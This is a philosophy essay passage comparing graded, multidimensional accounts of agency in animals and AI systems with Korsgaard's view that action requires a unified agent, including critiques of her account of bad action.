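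- *Autonomy* is the ability to start behaving without a prompt from outside. A system is more autonomous if it relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning* is the ability to take steps that pay off only later, provided that the system has learned their usefulness.
- *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. For Dung, it's enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

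Experiments can help place a creature on some of these scales, such as goal-directedness. A highly goal-directed creature chooses an action because of the outcome it expects, whereas a creature acting from habit repeats actions that were rewarded before. To tell them apart, psychologists might train a rat to press a lever for a particular food and then give it an aversion to that food, perhaps by making it ill. If the rat then presses the lever less, it was probably pressing to get the food.

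Dung treats a minimum of goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that moved at random could start itself up and knock over furniture, but it wouldn't be pursuing any goal. He thinks the other four dimensions can in principle vary independently of one another. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, may plan and reflect as well as anyone but have almost no efficacy.

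Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, focus more on regulation. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of tasks a system can handle. Their examples are old by now, but they show that one system can score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools, scores 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest. The car is more independent and has more effect on the physical world, but the model can do many more kinds of task. They also rate the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5. In three of the six possible pairings of these four systems, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

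The two schemes define "autonomy" and "efficacy" differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for each, because it composes its answers independently and those answers can influence what people do. Dung holds that a language model without added tools lacks both, since it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt and changes nothing unless someone acts on its text. They seem to agree about how the chatbot works and differ only in their definitions, so comparing their scores without checking those definitions would be misleading.

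Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available options
- having goals
- forming expectations about the value of each option
- deciding between options, for instance by their expected value
- planning and monitoring one's own progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
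- autonomy, meaning doing all this more or less without outside control

They find anything beyond the most basic agency hard to place on a single scale, but they count some very simple things as agents. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A "smart" robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room, checks for dust from time to time, and switches itself on or off accordingly. A grain of sand carried by the current might follow the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information from its surroundings to achieve anything.

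Barandiaran and colleagues would probably count the larva as an agent but not the vacuum cleaner. The larva may die if it settles in the wrong place, whereas a dirty floor does the vacuum cleaner no harm. A profile misses this difference because it covers only the seven listed capacities, and none of them concerns whether the goals matter to the system itself.

Chai and Railton also argue that their seven capacities form a connected "functional kind". Expectation combines representation with goals, decisions draw on expectations, and learning corrects them. Together, the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. This gives some support to the ladder view, because capacities that support one another may tend to rise together, and one number might then summarise them fairly well.

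Agency in living things may roughly form a single ladder. Dung notes that even bacteria have goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy in a minimal form, while planning and intentionality both require a fair amount of intelligence. A single ladder is more likely to mislead us about AI systems, which can be very strong on one capacity and have almost none of another.

Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* describes agency along eight dimensions, using a system that recommends videos as an example. The system is strongly goal-directed, because its training aims at keeping people watching, and it is fairly good at learning and adapting to each user. But it has no body, can't reflect on its goals, and acts only in response to users. People tend to recognise agents by features such as bodies and self-propelled movement, so they may not notice that the system is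 pursuing a goal in ways that undermine their own. Crook thinks the danger comes from this combination of effective goal pursuit and few outward signs of agency. An average score across the dimensions might make the system look like a weak agent, and therefore a fairly safe one.

### How a single score depends on weights

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 4, and show what happens when we try to turn profiles back into levels. The coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests software.

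| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality | Total with equal weights | Total with autonomy counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Bacterium | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 23 |

For Dung, one system has higher agency than another, without qualification, only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In symbols, profile a outranks profile b if

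aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i, and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one dimension j.

The bacterium and the coding agent both rank above the thermostat. Neither ranks above the other overall, because the bacterium ranks higher on autonomy and the coding agent ranks higher on efficacy, planning and intentionality.

We could still rank them by adding up the scores, but then we have to decide how much each dimension counts. With equal weights, the coding agent scores 15 and the bacterium 8. If autonomy counts five times as much as each of the other dimensions, the bacterium scores 24 and the coding agent 23. If autonomy has weight w and everything else has weight 1, the bacterium's total is 4 + 4w and the coding agent's is 13 + 2w, so the bacterium ranks higher when w is above 4.5. Someone who thinks agency is mainly about acting of one's own accord might choose a weight that high, but someone who wants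 to know how much work a system can do probably wouldn't.

The same problem arises whenever two profiles cross, meaning that each is ahead of the other on some capacity. Some positive weights then give the first profile the higher total and others give it to the second, so any claim that one is at a higher "level" depends on a choice of weights, even if nobody has stated that choice. If one profile outranks the other, it has the higher total whatever positive weights we use.

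Equal weights are also a choice, and they assume that a step up the autonomy scale is worth as much as a step up the planning scale. But the scores may only rank systems on each dimension. If we changed the top autonomy score from 4 to 12, the ranking on that dimension would stay the same, but with equal weights the bacterium would have the higher total, 16 to 15.

A single dimension can also combine several weighted factors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy by how much it can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, physical or accessible only through people. A system with limited powers in the physical world scores 3, the same as a system with comprehensive control of a simulation. They acknowledge that the relative weights may need to change from one use to another.

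The example also depends on the scores, and Dung would probably change some of them. He reserves high autonomy scores for systems that learn a good deal, and high goal-directedness scores for those that weigh the expected value of outcomes. If the bacterium scored only 2 for autonomy and 1 for goal-directedness, the coding agent would outrank it. But he also reserves high efficacy scores for systems that act on the physical world without human help or monitoring. A bacterium arguably does this and a supervised coding agent doesn't, so the profiles might still cross, on efficacy instead of autonomy.

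### What comes in degrees?

People who say that agency comes in degrees may mean only that capacities such as planning come in degrees, which hardly anyone denies. They may mean that *being an agent* comes in degrees, so that a coding agent is more of an agent than a thermostat. Or they may mean that the *moral weight* of agency comes in degrees, so that a being with more agency has stronger duties or deserves more consideration.

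None of these claims implies the next, though it's easy to slide from one to another. Some people drive much better than others, but they don't have more of a driving licence. Even if someone who plans ten years ahead is more of an agent than someone who lives from week to week, few of us would think it worse to break a promise to the planner.

Dung says that locked-in syndrome diminishes a person's agency. On his rule, she has less agency than someone who can move normally but is otherwise just like her. This doesn't by itself mean that she has less moral weight, because Dung leaves open whether agency gives a being moral status at all and, if so, which dimension of agency matters.

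Long and colleagues connect levels of agency with moral concern. Intentional agents may have interests, because their lives might go better when they get what they want. Reflective agents can also have preferences about how they relate to others. Rational agents can make agreements and, on Kantian views, deserve a kind of respect that goes beyond compassion. But these are different sorts of moral significance, and it isn't obvious that they are increasing amounts of the same thing. Long and colleagues also claim only that there is a realistic possibility that agency without consciousness is enough for moral concern.

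An account of agency can set a minimum and still allow for degrees. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) requires an agent to have five things: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters in a situation, constraint and feedback. A system that entirely lacks one of these isn't an agent, however capable it is. Systems that have all five can be agents to different degrees, depending on how fully they have each. Dung's requirement of minimal goal-directedness works in much the same way.

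A graded capacity can be the basis for an all-or-nothing status. Judgement develops gradually through adolescence, but in most countries people become legal adults on their eighteenth birthday, and a nineteen-year-old is as much an adult in law as a forty-year-old. The law draws a line because banks and courts need a definite answer, and because testing everyone's maturity would be slow, expensive and open to abuse. Some sixteen-year-olds are more sensible than some adults, but the line can still be reasonable if it is clear and gets most cases roughly right.

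The law can set different thresholds for different purposes. In England, a child can be guilty of a crime at ten but generally can't make binding contracts until eighteen. We might similarly want one threshold for calling an AI system an agent in a safety regulation and a very different one for blaming it.

Age is only a proxy for maturity, but a status can also depend directly on a capacity without varying with it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared this to being inside a circle, where points near the centre and points near the edge are equally inside. He thought that everyone with a minimum capacity for moral personality has an equal claim to justice, even if some people have much more of that capacity than others. So showing that planning or reflection comes in degrees doesn't settle whether agency or responsibility does.

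### Does blame need a threshold?

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that AI ethics would do better without a threshold that sharply divides agents from everything else. One example is Himma's view that an agent must be capable of intentional mental states that can directly cause its actions, which he thinks requires consciousness. Symons and Abumusab ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants would pass such tests, and whether even ordinary adults always do. They also object that excluding nearly all machines makes it harder to think about how machines differ.

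Suppose a Tesla crashes on autopilot. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, we need to separate the software's decisions from the driver's. Symons and Abumusab think this requires asking what kind of agency the car has, though the car itself needn't be blameworthy. They add that the car may have more agency on a quiet motorway than in a busy city centre, and hardly any in social matters. When an ambulance needs to get past, people in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement, while people in San Francisco might find this alarming. A human driver usually knows the local custom, but the software may not.

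Anti-lock brakes are a simpler case. When a wheel is about to lock, the system rapidly releases and reapplies the brake, faster than any driver could. Symons and Abumusab conclude that the driver isn't morally responsible for what the control module decides, because the decision happens too quickly for her to be conscious of it. In their view, we can't assign responsibility properly if we consider only the kind of agency that human psychology makes possible.

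These cases are good evidence that we need detailed descriptions of what machines can do, but it's less clear that they count against a threshold for agency. Investigators can use logs to find out whether the software or the driver turned the wheel, but that doesn't show that the software is an agent, any more than tracing a crash to a burst tyre shows that the tyre is one. The contrast between the motorway and the city centre might just be a difference in how well the car drives. Borderline cases are also compatible with a real distinction. Newborns can't read and most adults can, even though nobody can say exactly when a child learned to.

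A defender of a threshold can reply that blame needs one. We can blame people more or less, but whether something can be blamed at all looks like a yes-or-no question. Long and colleagues point out that when a hurricane kills someone, we can call the death bad, but when a rational agent knowingly kills someone, we also call the killing wrong. It would be strange to assign the hurricane even slight guilt, or to assign more guilt to a more complicated storm. The traditional requirement that a moral agent can deliberate rationally would explain the difference.

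On this reply, blame can still vary with capacity once someone is above the minimum, and the minimum itself may be vague. Courts, for example, often treat a fourteen-year-old more leniently than an adult who did the same thing, partly because her judgement is less developed. But a purely graded account seems to leave unexplained what would make resentment appropriate. If the customer with the coffee machine wants to know whether she can fairly resent the shop's assistant, learning that it scores 15 for agency doesn't help her.

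Symons and Abumusab could accept all of this. They distinguish agency in general from moral agency, and they take no position on whether moral agency has a threshold. Agency might vary by degrees from the sponge larva upwards, with a minimum degree required only for blame.

That minimum would have to concern the right capacities. Longer plans and more tools could raise a coding agent's total considerably without helping it understand a moral objection. Of Dung's five dimensions, intentionality seems the most relevant, since an agent that answers for what it did has to treat some considerations as reasons. But even the highest score for intentionality might not be enough for accountability. Shoemaker thinks accountability also requires empathy, which none of the five dimensions measures. Dung deliberately leaves moral agency aside, so we can't determine an AI system's accountability from his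 profile.

Unity is harder to treat as one dimension among several. Crook includes "structural coherence" as one of the eight dimensions and rates the video recommender highly on it, because training adjusts all its parts to serve a single objective. On this approach, a system with very little unity could make up for it on other dimensions. Korsgaard allows that some actions are more fully actions than others, but she would reject this trade-off because she thinks unity is necessary for acting at all.

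## Why does Korsgaard think that only a unified agent can act?

Korsgaard thinks that other capacities can't make up for a lack of unity, because without unity there is nobody for an action to belong to. She set out the argument in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) and developed it in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009). She wants to explain both what makes a movement someone's action and why moral principles have authority over us. Her answer to both is that we have to make ourselves into unified agents by choosing our actions on principle, which she calls *self-constitution*.

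### Who chooses between reason and desire?

Suppose a man on a diet takes a second slice of cake. On a familiar view, which Korsgaard calls the *combat model*, his reason and his appetite fought and his appetite won. In her 1999 paper, she objects that if what he does is just the outcome of a contest between forces inside him, it's hard to see how eating the cake differs from blushing or having a spasm.

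Even if we add that the man himself chooses which force to follow, he has no basis for choosing unless he identifies with reason or appetite. If he compares their merits, he has already identified with reason, since comparing merits is what reason does, and then it's puzzling how he could ever choose the cake.

Korsgaard prefers a *constitutional model*, which she finds in Plato's *Republic*. Plato compares the soul to a city with three classes: rulers, soldiers who carry out the rulers' orders, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who provide for everyone's needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit (the source of anger and indignation) and appetite. On Korsgaard's reading, these parts have different jobs in a single process. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision. This happens even when the parts don't conflict. If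 a thirsty woman sees nothing wrong with the water and drinks it, her reason has still accepted her appetite's proposal to drink.

The comparison with a city also suggests what makes an action belong to a whole. A Spartan's attack on an Athenian is an attack by Sparta only if he is a soldier acting under the direction of its rulers, following the city's procedures. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Michael Garnett's critical notice of the 2009 book, gives a modern example. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but the same demand from the foreign minister is Canada's, because Canada's rules give the minister that role.

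On this model, Korsgaard says, we identify with our whole constitution, and with reason only because our constitution gives it the job of ruling. She compares this to Kant's view of the state. Kant thought a government was despotic if whoever held power ruled directly, even if that was the majority. People govern themselves only through a constitution that binds everyone, including those in charge. Similarly, a person isn't unified, and so doesn't act, merely because one part of her has subdued the rest, even if that part is reason.

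### The argument step by step

Korsgaard's argument, put together from both works, runs roughly as follows:

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end. If you open a window to cool a room, you make yourself the cause of its getting cooler.
2. You therefore have to be a *cause*, which means taking steps that can bring about your end. Korsgaard calls this *efficacy*. She connects it with Kant's hypothetical imperative, which tells anyone who wills an end to will the means to it.
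3. The cause also has to be *you*. Korsgaard calls this *autonomy*.
4. If a force working in you or on you produces a movement, then you aren't the cause of it.
5. So an action has to come from you as a whole.
6. A self-conscious creature can step back from its impulses, so it isn't automatically a whole. It becomes one by choosing which impulses to act on, according to a principle that it regards as its own.
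7. This principle has to be universal, because a creature that chose without any general principle would be nothing more than its separate impulses.

The last step leads to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that we should act only on maxims we can will as universal laws. A maxim is roughly a plan to do a certain thing for a certain purpose.

If the argument works, the two imperatives are *constitutive standards* of action, meaning standards that something must meet to some extent to be an action at all. We can't escape them by refusing to act, since choosing not to act is itself something we do. So if someone asks why we should care about reasons, Korsgaard can reply that we are already trying to follow them whenever we try to do anything.

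The argument so far does not show that an agent must be moral. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative from the *moral law*, which requires us to act only on maxims that all rational beings could follow together in a workable system of cooperation. A gangster might have general principles that nobody else could accept. To rule out such principles, Korsgaard needs further arguments that our principles must cover all rational beings and that our reasons must be *public*, meaning that they have force for other people too.

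Step 4 seems right about tremors and seizures. The move to step 5 is less secure, because an action might come from something between an isolated force and the whole person. A woman who helps a stranger out of sympathy might say that her sympathy represents her, whatever her other motives are. Korsgaard would ask what gives it the authority to do that. A foreign minister's authority comes from the rules of the whole country, and she thinks a motive needs something similar. But as Garnett points out, the comparison with a city is an analogy and doesn't by itself show that a person needs a constitution. So much of the argument depends on whether Korsgaard can show that we need a principle.

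### Can we choose without a principle?

Suppose Maria wants to go to a concert but also wants to finish a report due in the morning. She stays at home because she puts deadlines before entertainment. Korsgaard thinks Maria can regard this choice as her own only if she regards the principle behind it as expressing *her*. If the principle were just a third force that happened to push in the same direction as her wish to finish the report, Maria would only have been watching a conflict between forces within her.

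Korsgaard contrasts this with *particularistic willing*, which means acting on a reason that applies to one case and has no implications for any other. She thinks this is impossible. Someone who willed this way would have no principle separate from her impulses, so she could only identify with each impulse as it came along. She would be "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses", with no one there to choose.

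Maria's principle need only be "provisionally universal", which means that she is prepared to revise it if she meets a case she hadn't thought of. If her sister goes into labour, she can abandon the report and still have been acting on a principle. Even someone who does whatever she feels like has a universal principle in this sense, since she treats every inclination as a reason. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, describes acting on every passing whim as particularistic willing, but Korsgaard explicitly denies that a general policy of following one's inclinations is particularistic.

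Garnett doubts that we need even this much. Maria might identify with a higher-order desire, such as a desire that her ambition win. She wouldn't experience this desire as a third force, because identifying with it means regarding it as an expression of herself. Korsgaard could object, as Watson did to Frankfurt, that Maria might be alienated from this desire too. But Maria could also step back from her principle about deadlines, for example if she realises that she only has it because her father was strict.

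In the introduction to her 2008 collection, *The Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard says this regress of principles can end with principles constitutive of deciding itself. Garnett thinks she may be right but points out that she can't assume it here, because her argument against particularistic willing is meant to show that action has such principles.

Garnett's most vivid counterexample comes from Harry Frankfurt. A mother considers giving her child up for adoption and concludes that she has better reason to do so. When it is time to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it and sides with her desire to keep the child, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. Garnett sees no good reason to deny that she acts, and her decision seems to reveal who she is better than her earlier reasoning did.

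Korsgaard discusses a similar possibility in a footnote, that a person could distinguish herself from her impulses by thinking of each one, "I am the one who acts on that incentive". Korsgaard replies that "that incentive" can only mean "the one I am acting on now", so the thought has no content. But Garnett points out that the mother can describe her desire. She knows that it's a desire to keep a child and that other mothers have such desires, but she doesn't want every desire of this type to win. In the same way, a toddler can know that his blanket is a blanket without wanting any blanket but his own.

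Korsgaard might reply that the mother has an unspoken principle, such as that a parent who feels this strongly may keep her child. But if we credit her with a principle merely because she acted, the claim that every human action has one becomes almost empty. I think the example shows that a single act can be someone's own without a general principle behind it. The argument is more convincing about a whole life. If none of the mother's choices were connected, it would be hard to say that one person was making them. But this only shows that an agent needs some continuity, which habits, attachments or plans might also provide.

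### Animals act too

Korsgaard thinks that beings without reflection, such as animals, can act, though people often summarise her as saying that only reflective beings can, because so much of her argument is about reflection and principle. In a passage that David Thompson quotes in *Body as the Unity of Action*, she says that she seems to have to give up either the claim that Kant's imperatives are constitutive of action or the claim that animals act. She tries to keep both, and her book has a section on "Non-rational action".

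Her solution, as Kohler explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, is that every action combines an incentive with a principle. An incentive is a way of representing something that already has some pull, as when a hawk sees a vole as something to chase. In animals, instinct supplies the principle by connecting certain kinds of representation with certain kinds of response. If the sight of the vole moved the hawk's wings directly, the hawk would be a puppet of its perceptions. But the hawk's instincts are part of its nature, so Korsgaard thinks a movement governed by them comes from the hawk as a whole.

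Thompson illustrates this with a giraffe. When a giraffe stretches its neck to reach leaves, it acts in accordance with its nature. When it accidentally falls off a cliff, it hasn't done anything, so it hasn't acted badly.

An animal can also learn, and can choose between means to an end, such as different places to hide. But it can't ask whether hiding is worthwhile. A person in danger can stay put because she decides that her fear isn't a good enough reason to run. So Korsgaard recognises two forms of autonomy. An animal moves according to principles that its nature gives it, whereas a human being can choose her principles.

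Korsgaard thinks unity is a special problem for humans because we are self-conscious. She compares the beginning of human self-consciousness to the expulsion from the Garden of Eden. An animal's instincts structure its perceptions so that it "nearly always already knows what to do", as she puts it in a passage that Chappell quotes. But once we become aware of an impulse to run, we can ask whether we should, and we need a principle to answer. Self-consciousness divides us into the part that wants to run and the part that has to decide, and we have to become unified again by choosing.

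According to Kohler, Korsgaard thinks there is no sharp line in nature between action and non-action, because there is none between perceiving something and merely registering a stimulus. She still thinks an agent must have some representation of the world, which Burge's primitive agents can lack, but it can be far simpler than a creature capable of conscious reflection.

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard argues that having a self is also a matter of degree, which depends on how integrated a creature's point of view is, both at one time and over time. An animal's self becomes more unified if what happens to it on one occasion changes how it sees the world on another. A regularly beaten dog may become fearful, even if it can't remember any particular beating. An animal that digs a burrow has a place to come back to at the end of the day. Korsgaard thinks Kant was too extreme in reserving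 a unified consciousness for humans. In her view, humans differ from other animals in taking a much more active part in unifying themselves.

Intention seems to come in degrees as well. If a fish keeps biting at a piece of tinsel, it doesn't much matter whether we say it's trying to eat or just snapping at something bright. If a cleverer fish stops once it notices the tinsel isn't food, we have better reason to say it was trying to eat.

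The paper is mainly about what can be good or bad for animals, not about action. Korsgaard suggests that things can matter to a creature only to the extent that it has a unified self, though she says in a footnote that she is ambivalent about this. Her more basic claim, that selves can be more or less unified, doesn't depend on it.

Thompson thinks Korsgaard's account of animals doesn't fit with the rest of her theory. A creature can live up to its nature to a greater or lesser degree, but he thinks a categorical imperative either governs someone or doesn't. He also accuses Korsgaard of using "principle" in two senses. In Aristotle, a principle is a source that explains how a thing is, such as a giraffe's nature, while in Kant it is more like a rule that someone consciously adopts.

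This seems partly right, since a giraffe doesn't adopt anything. Korsgaard can reply that instincts and rules both count as principles because each determines how the whole creature responds to an incentive. But then animals and people are unified in quite different ways, and an argument about why a reflective person needs a rule can't show that a giraffe is unified.

So Korsgaard allows that selves can be more or less unified, that actions can be better or worse as actions, and that there is no exact point in nature where action begins. But some of her claims are all-or-nothing. A movement that in no way comes from the creature as a whole isn't an action, however useful or complicated it is. And a self-conscious creature with no principle at all is a heap of impulses, not a weak agent.

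### How is bad action possible?

Suppose a plumber adds £200 to a bill for parts he never fitted. If actions have to conform to rational principles, and these include moral principles, it seems that he hasn't really acted and that something in him wrote the bill instead. This would be strange, and it would make him hard to blame.

Korsgaard finds the same difficulty in Plato and Kant. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a gang of thieves couldn't achieve anything if they were unjust to one another, and that injustice within a single person has the same effect, so a completely unjust person couldn't do anything. Kant sometimes seems to say that only conduct governed by the categorical imperative is free, and that desire merely causes the rest.

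Korsgaard replies by comparing actions to houses. A house is a habitable shelter, so a good house has a waterproof roof and properly sealed corners. A mansion that blocks the neighbours' view of a lake may be bad for the neighbourhood, but that doesn't make it a bad *house*. A house with a leaking roof is bad by the standards for houses, so Korsgaard calls it *defective*, but it's still a house unless it falls too far short of them. Even a careless builder must make some effort to keep the rain out, or he isn't building a house. In her view, bad action is likewise the same activity as good action, done badly.

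Korsgaard illustrates defective action with a woman called Harriet, based on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet has all the normal powers of reflection and full legal rights, but whenever she has to make an important decision, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Emma doesn't cause Harriet's actions, since Harriet chooses to follow her advice. So Harriet governs herself in one sense, but badly, because she lets someone else make her decisions. Korsgaard thinks a person who acts from self-love is similar. His desires don't force him to do anything, but he follows them without enough thought.

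Plato offers a more detailed account. He describes five ways of governing a soul, each named after a form of government, and Korsgaard treats four of them as defective:

| Kind of soul | What governs it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aristocratic | Reason, for the good of the whole person | Nothing: its unity doesn't depend on favourable circumstances |
| Timocratic | Honour | It may be unable to surrender, even when surrender would be best for the city it is fighting for |
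| Oligarchic | Prudence and long-term gain | It represses its unprofitable desires, and a strong enough temptation can make it lose control |
| Democratic | Whatever desire comes along | It holds together only if its desires happen to fit |
| Tyrannical | A single obsession | It subordinates everything to the obsession and loses touch with reality |

Korsgaard illustrates the democratic soul with a student called Jeremy. He sits down one evening to study for an exam, feels restless, and goes out for a walk. On the way he notices an interesting book in a shop, but before he can look at it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. While he waits for his drink, the noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home, where his head hurts too much for him to study. He has done almost nothing he set out to do. His impulses might have fitted together better on another evening, but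 only by luck.

Garnett accepts that actions, like houses, can be defective, but he doubts that Korsgaard has found the right scale for measuring how defective they are. Her argument against particularistic willing seems to leave only two options, having a principle or being a heap of impulses. Jeremy has a principle, which is to follow his strongest current desire. Korsgaard explains bad action by pointing out that some constitutions are better than others, but it doesn't follow that *having* a constitution comes in degrees. A country with a bad constitution may have a constitution just as much as a country with a good one.

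He also argues that Korsgaard changes what she means by "unity". At first, a unified agent is one with procedures that allow some part of her to speak for the whole. Any constitution, including Jeremy's, can provide such procedures. Later, unity means something like a stable and harmonious character, which only the aristocratic soul has completely. Even if action requires the first kind of unity, it may not require the second.

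Garnett shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts clash. A house needs some sort of unity, since a pile of bricks isn't a house, but this doesn't mean that Gehry's house is defective. Republican constitutions likewise separate powers on purpose, which doesn't make them worse.

It isn't even clear that Jeremy lacks unity. He never wills an end while refusing the means to it, since he drops each end once he wants something else more. Garnett also imagines a virtuous Jeremy who has the same evening. In this version, the book is a rare edition that he has long wanted to give his father, and he is in love with Neil. He has a good reason for each change of plan, but he still goes home with a headache, having accomplished nothing. So the failed evening doesn't show that something is wrong with Jeremy's constitution.

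Korsgaard could answer that the virtuous Jeremy was unlucky, whereas the original Jeremy cannot shape his desires to work together. This difference seems real, and it probably makes the original Jeremy a less effective agent over the years. But he still chose to go for a walk and to accept Neil's invitation. If those were his actions, the stronger kind of unity improves an agent's life but isn't necessary for each action.

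### Wicked people who hold together

The example of Jeremy makes badness and disunity seem more closely connected than they are. Suppose a woman runs a fake charity for twenty years. She keeps careful accounts, lives modestly to avoid suspicion, and never acts on a whim. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, argues that people with bad or evil ends often reflect carefully on how to achieve them, and may be well unified agents by Korsgaard's description.

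Korsgaard might say that the fraudster, like the oligarch, stays unified only because she hasn't met a strong enough temptation. But people committed to justice can fail under pressure too. In the 1999 paper, Korsgaard considers an honest person who gives away a secret under torture. In her view, this person made an unconditional commitment to justice and failed to keep it, whereas nobody can commit to being just only until things get difficult.

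This is a good point about what it means to commit oneself to justice. But the fraudster may be just as unconditionally committed to money, and Korsgaard admits in two notes that she has more work to do. If there were a coherent principle of self-interest by which a person could govern herself, the objection would suggest that she could constitute herself as an egoist, so Korsgaard needs to examine whether there is one. She also says that the tyrant's unity isn't fragile like the oligarch's. She compares the tyrant to a psychotic person who organises everything around a delusion, but calls this only a sketch.

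Chappell partly defends Korsgaard by arguing that terrifyingly effective villains, such as Richard III and Vito Corleone, tend to be fictional, whereas real ones are often bad at getting things done. In his later years Hitler stayed in bed until ten, ranted at his generals in the morning and slept in the afternoon, while Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. But Chappell concedes that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. And even if effective wicked people are rare, a few would be enough to show that wickedness doesn't have to undermine agency, because Korsgaard's claim is about what action requires rather than how wicked people usually turn out.

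Pauer-Studer also sees a conflict within the theory. Korsgaard explains bad action by saying that people can govern themselves by the wrong law, but she justifies morality by saying that the law of an autonomous will is the categorical imperative. If autonomy commits us to the right law, it's hard to see how an autonomous person could choose the wrong one.

Separating the categorical imperative from the moral law eases this conflict. The fraudster may have a universal principle, and so be a genuine agent, while breaking the moral law, which everyone could follow together. But then we need another reason to think her immorality makes her defective *as an agent*.

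Korsgaard considers our relation to our own future through an example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate. He fears that he will become conservative with age, so he signs a contract to give the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to release him from it, even if he asks her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons. If he needs to share reasons with his future self to be one agent over time, then reasons can't be private to whoever has them at the moment, and other people's reasons may have a claim on him too.

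Garnett replies that private reasons can also unite a person over time. Suppose the nobleman thinks that each nobleman has a duty to his own serfs. This gives him a reason to hand over the land both now and when he is older, so he can regard his later refusal as a mistake by his own standards. But the duty gives nobody else a reason to help his serfs, so his reason is private. It also seems that a person can be at odds with her future self without being immoral. A thoroughly virtuous person could have good reason to plot against her future self if she had evidence that she would lose her moral judgement.

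Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, concludes that if self-constitution is the key to agency, we must abandon the Platonic and Kantian parts of Korsgaard's account, because they leave no adequate room for evil people. Pauer-Studer proposes a less drastic change, which is to treat the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality but not of action as such. A chess player who moves a pawn illegally by mistake is still playing chess, but if she keeps ignoring the rules, her opponent will conclude that she has stopped playing. Similarly, someone can occasionally break moral rules and remain a moral agent, but may lose that status by rejecting morality altogether. On this view, the fraudster's lies can be fully her own actions.

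I find this more plausible than the claim that immoral actions are always defective as actions. It is also compatible with much of Korsgaard's account of action, since an action may need to come from a whole agent even if that agent is wicked.

### How far does this conflict with levels of agency?

Korsgaard can accept much of a theory of levels. She thinks that animals act without reflecting, that people can choose their principles, and that the unity of a self varies from one creature to another. She has no reason to object if Long and colleagues say that reflective agency adds something to intentional agency. She also doesn't need a sharp boundary between the simplest agents and everything else.

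Korsgaard would object to treating unity as just one more capacity to add to the others. On her view, planning and efficacy count towards an agent's abilities only if there is an agent to have them. Five people who each have a different plan for a garden may have excellent foresight between them, but unless they have some way of deciding together, they have no plan as a group, and making each of them cleverer wouldn't give them one. Her requirement is like Dung's requirement of minimal goal-directedness, except that hers concerns where the behaviour comes from.

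If Garnett is right, that minimum has to be the modest kind of unity. Something must be able to speak for the whole, but the whole needn't be harmonious, virtuous or immune to temptation. The more demanding kind of unity could still be one of the dimensions in a profile, and an agent with less of it might compensate in other ways.

Korsgaard's story about the Garden of Eden suggests that becoming able to reflect could make a creature either more or less of an agent. This is a deeper disagreement with the simple ladder, on which reflection is an extra capacity and so can only make something more of an agent. A deer that hears a twig snap runs, and the running is its own action. If the deer could ask whether its fear was a good reason to run, but had no way of settling the question, it would lose the unity that its instincts had given it, despite having gained a capacity.

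## Which levels of agency do current AI systems reach?

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny a robot vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent". Formosa and colleagues think that a bacterium is an agent but that no current AI system is, including robot vacuum cleaners and systems that write software. The two groups would probably agree about what these machines do, but they use different criteria for agency. Chai and Railton look for capacities such as representing the surroundings and learning from mistakes, while Formosa and colleagues also require self-defined goals and a body that engages with the world.

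Wong distinguishes two approaches to such cases. The architectural approach is to take beings that clearly act, work out what inside them makes this possible, and look for it elsewhere. The behavioural approach relies only on watching and interacting with the system, as a field biologist would with an unknown species. Sceptics about AI mostly argue from architecture, while most tests of goal pursuit are behavioural. A good test result therefore refutes the sceptics only if their architectural requirements are mistaken or current systems meet them.

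### Goals from outside

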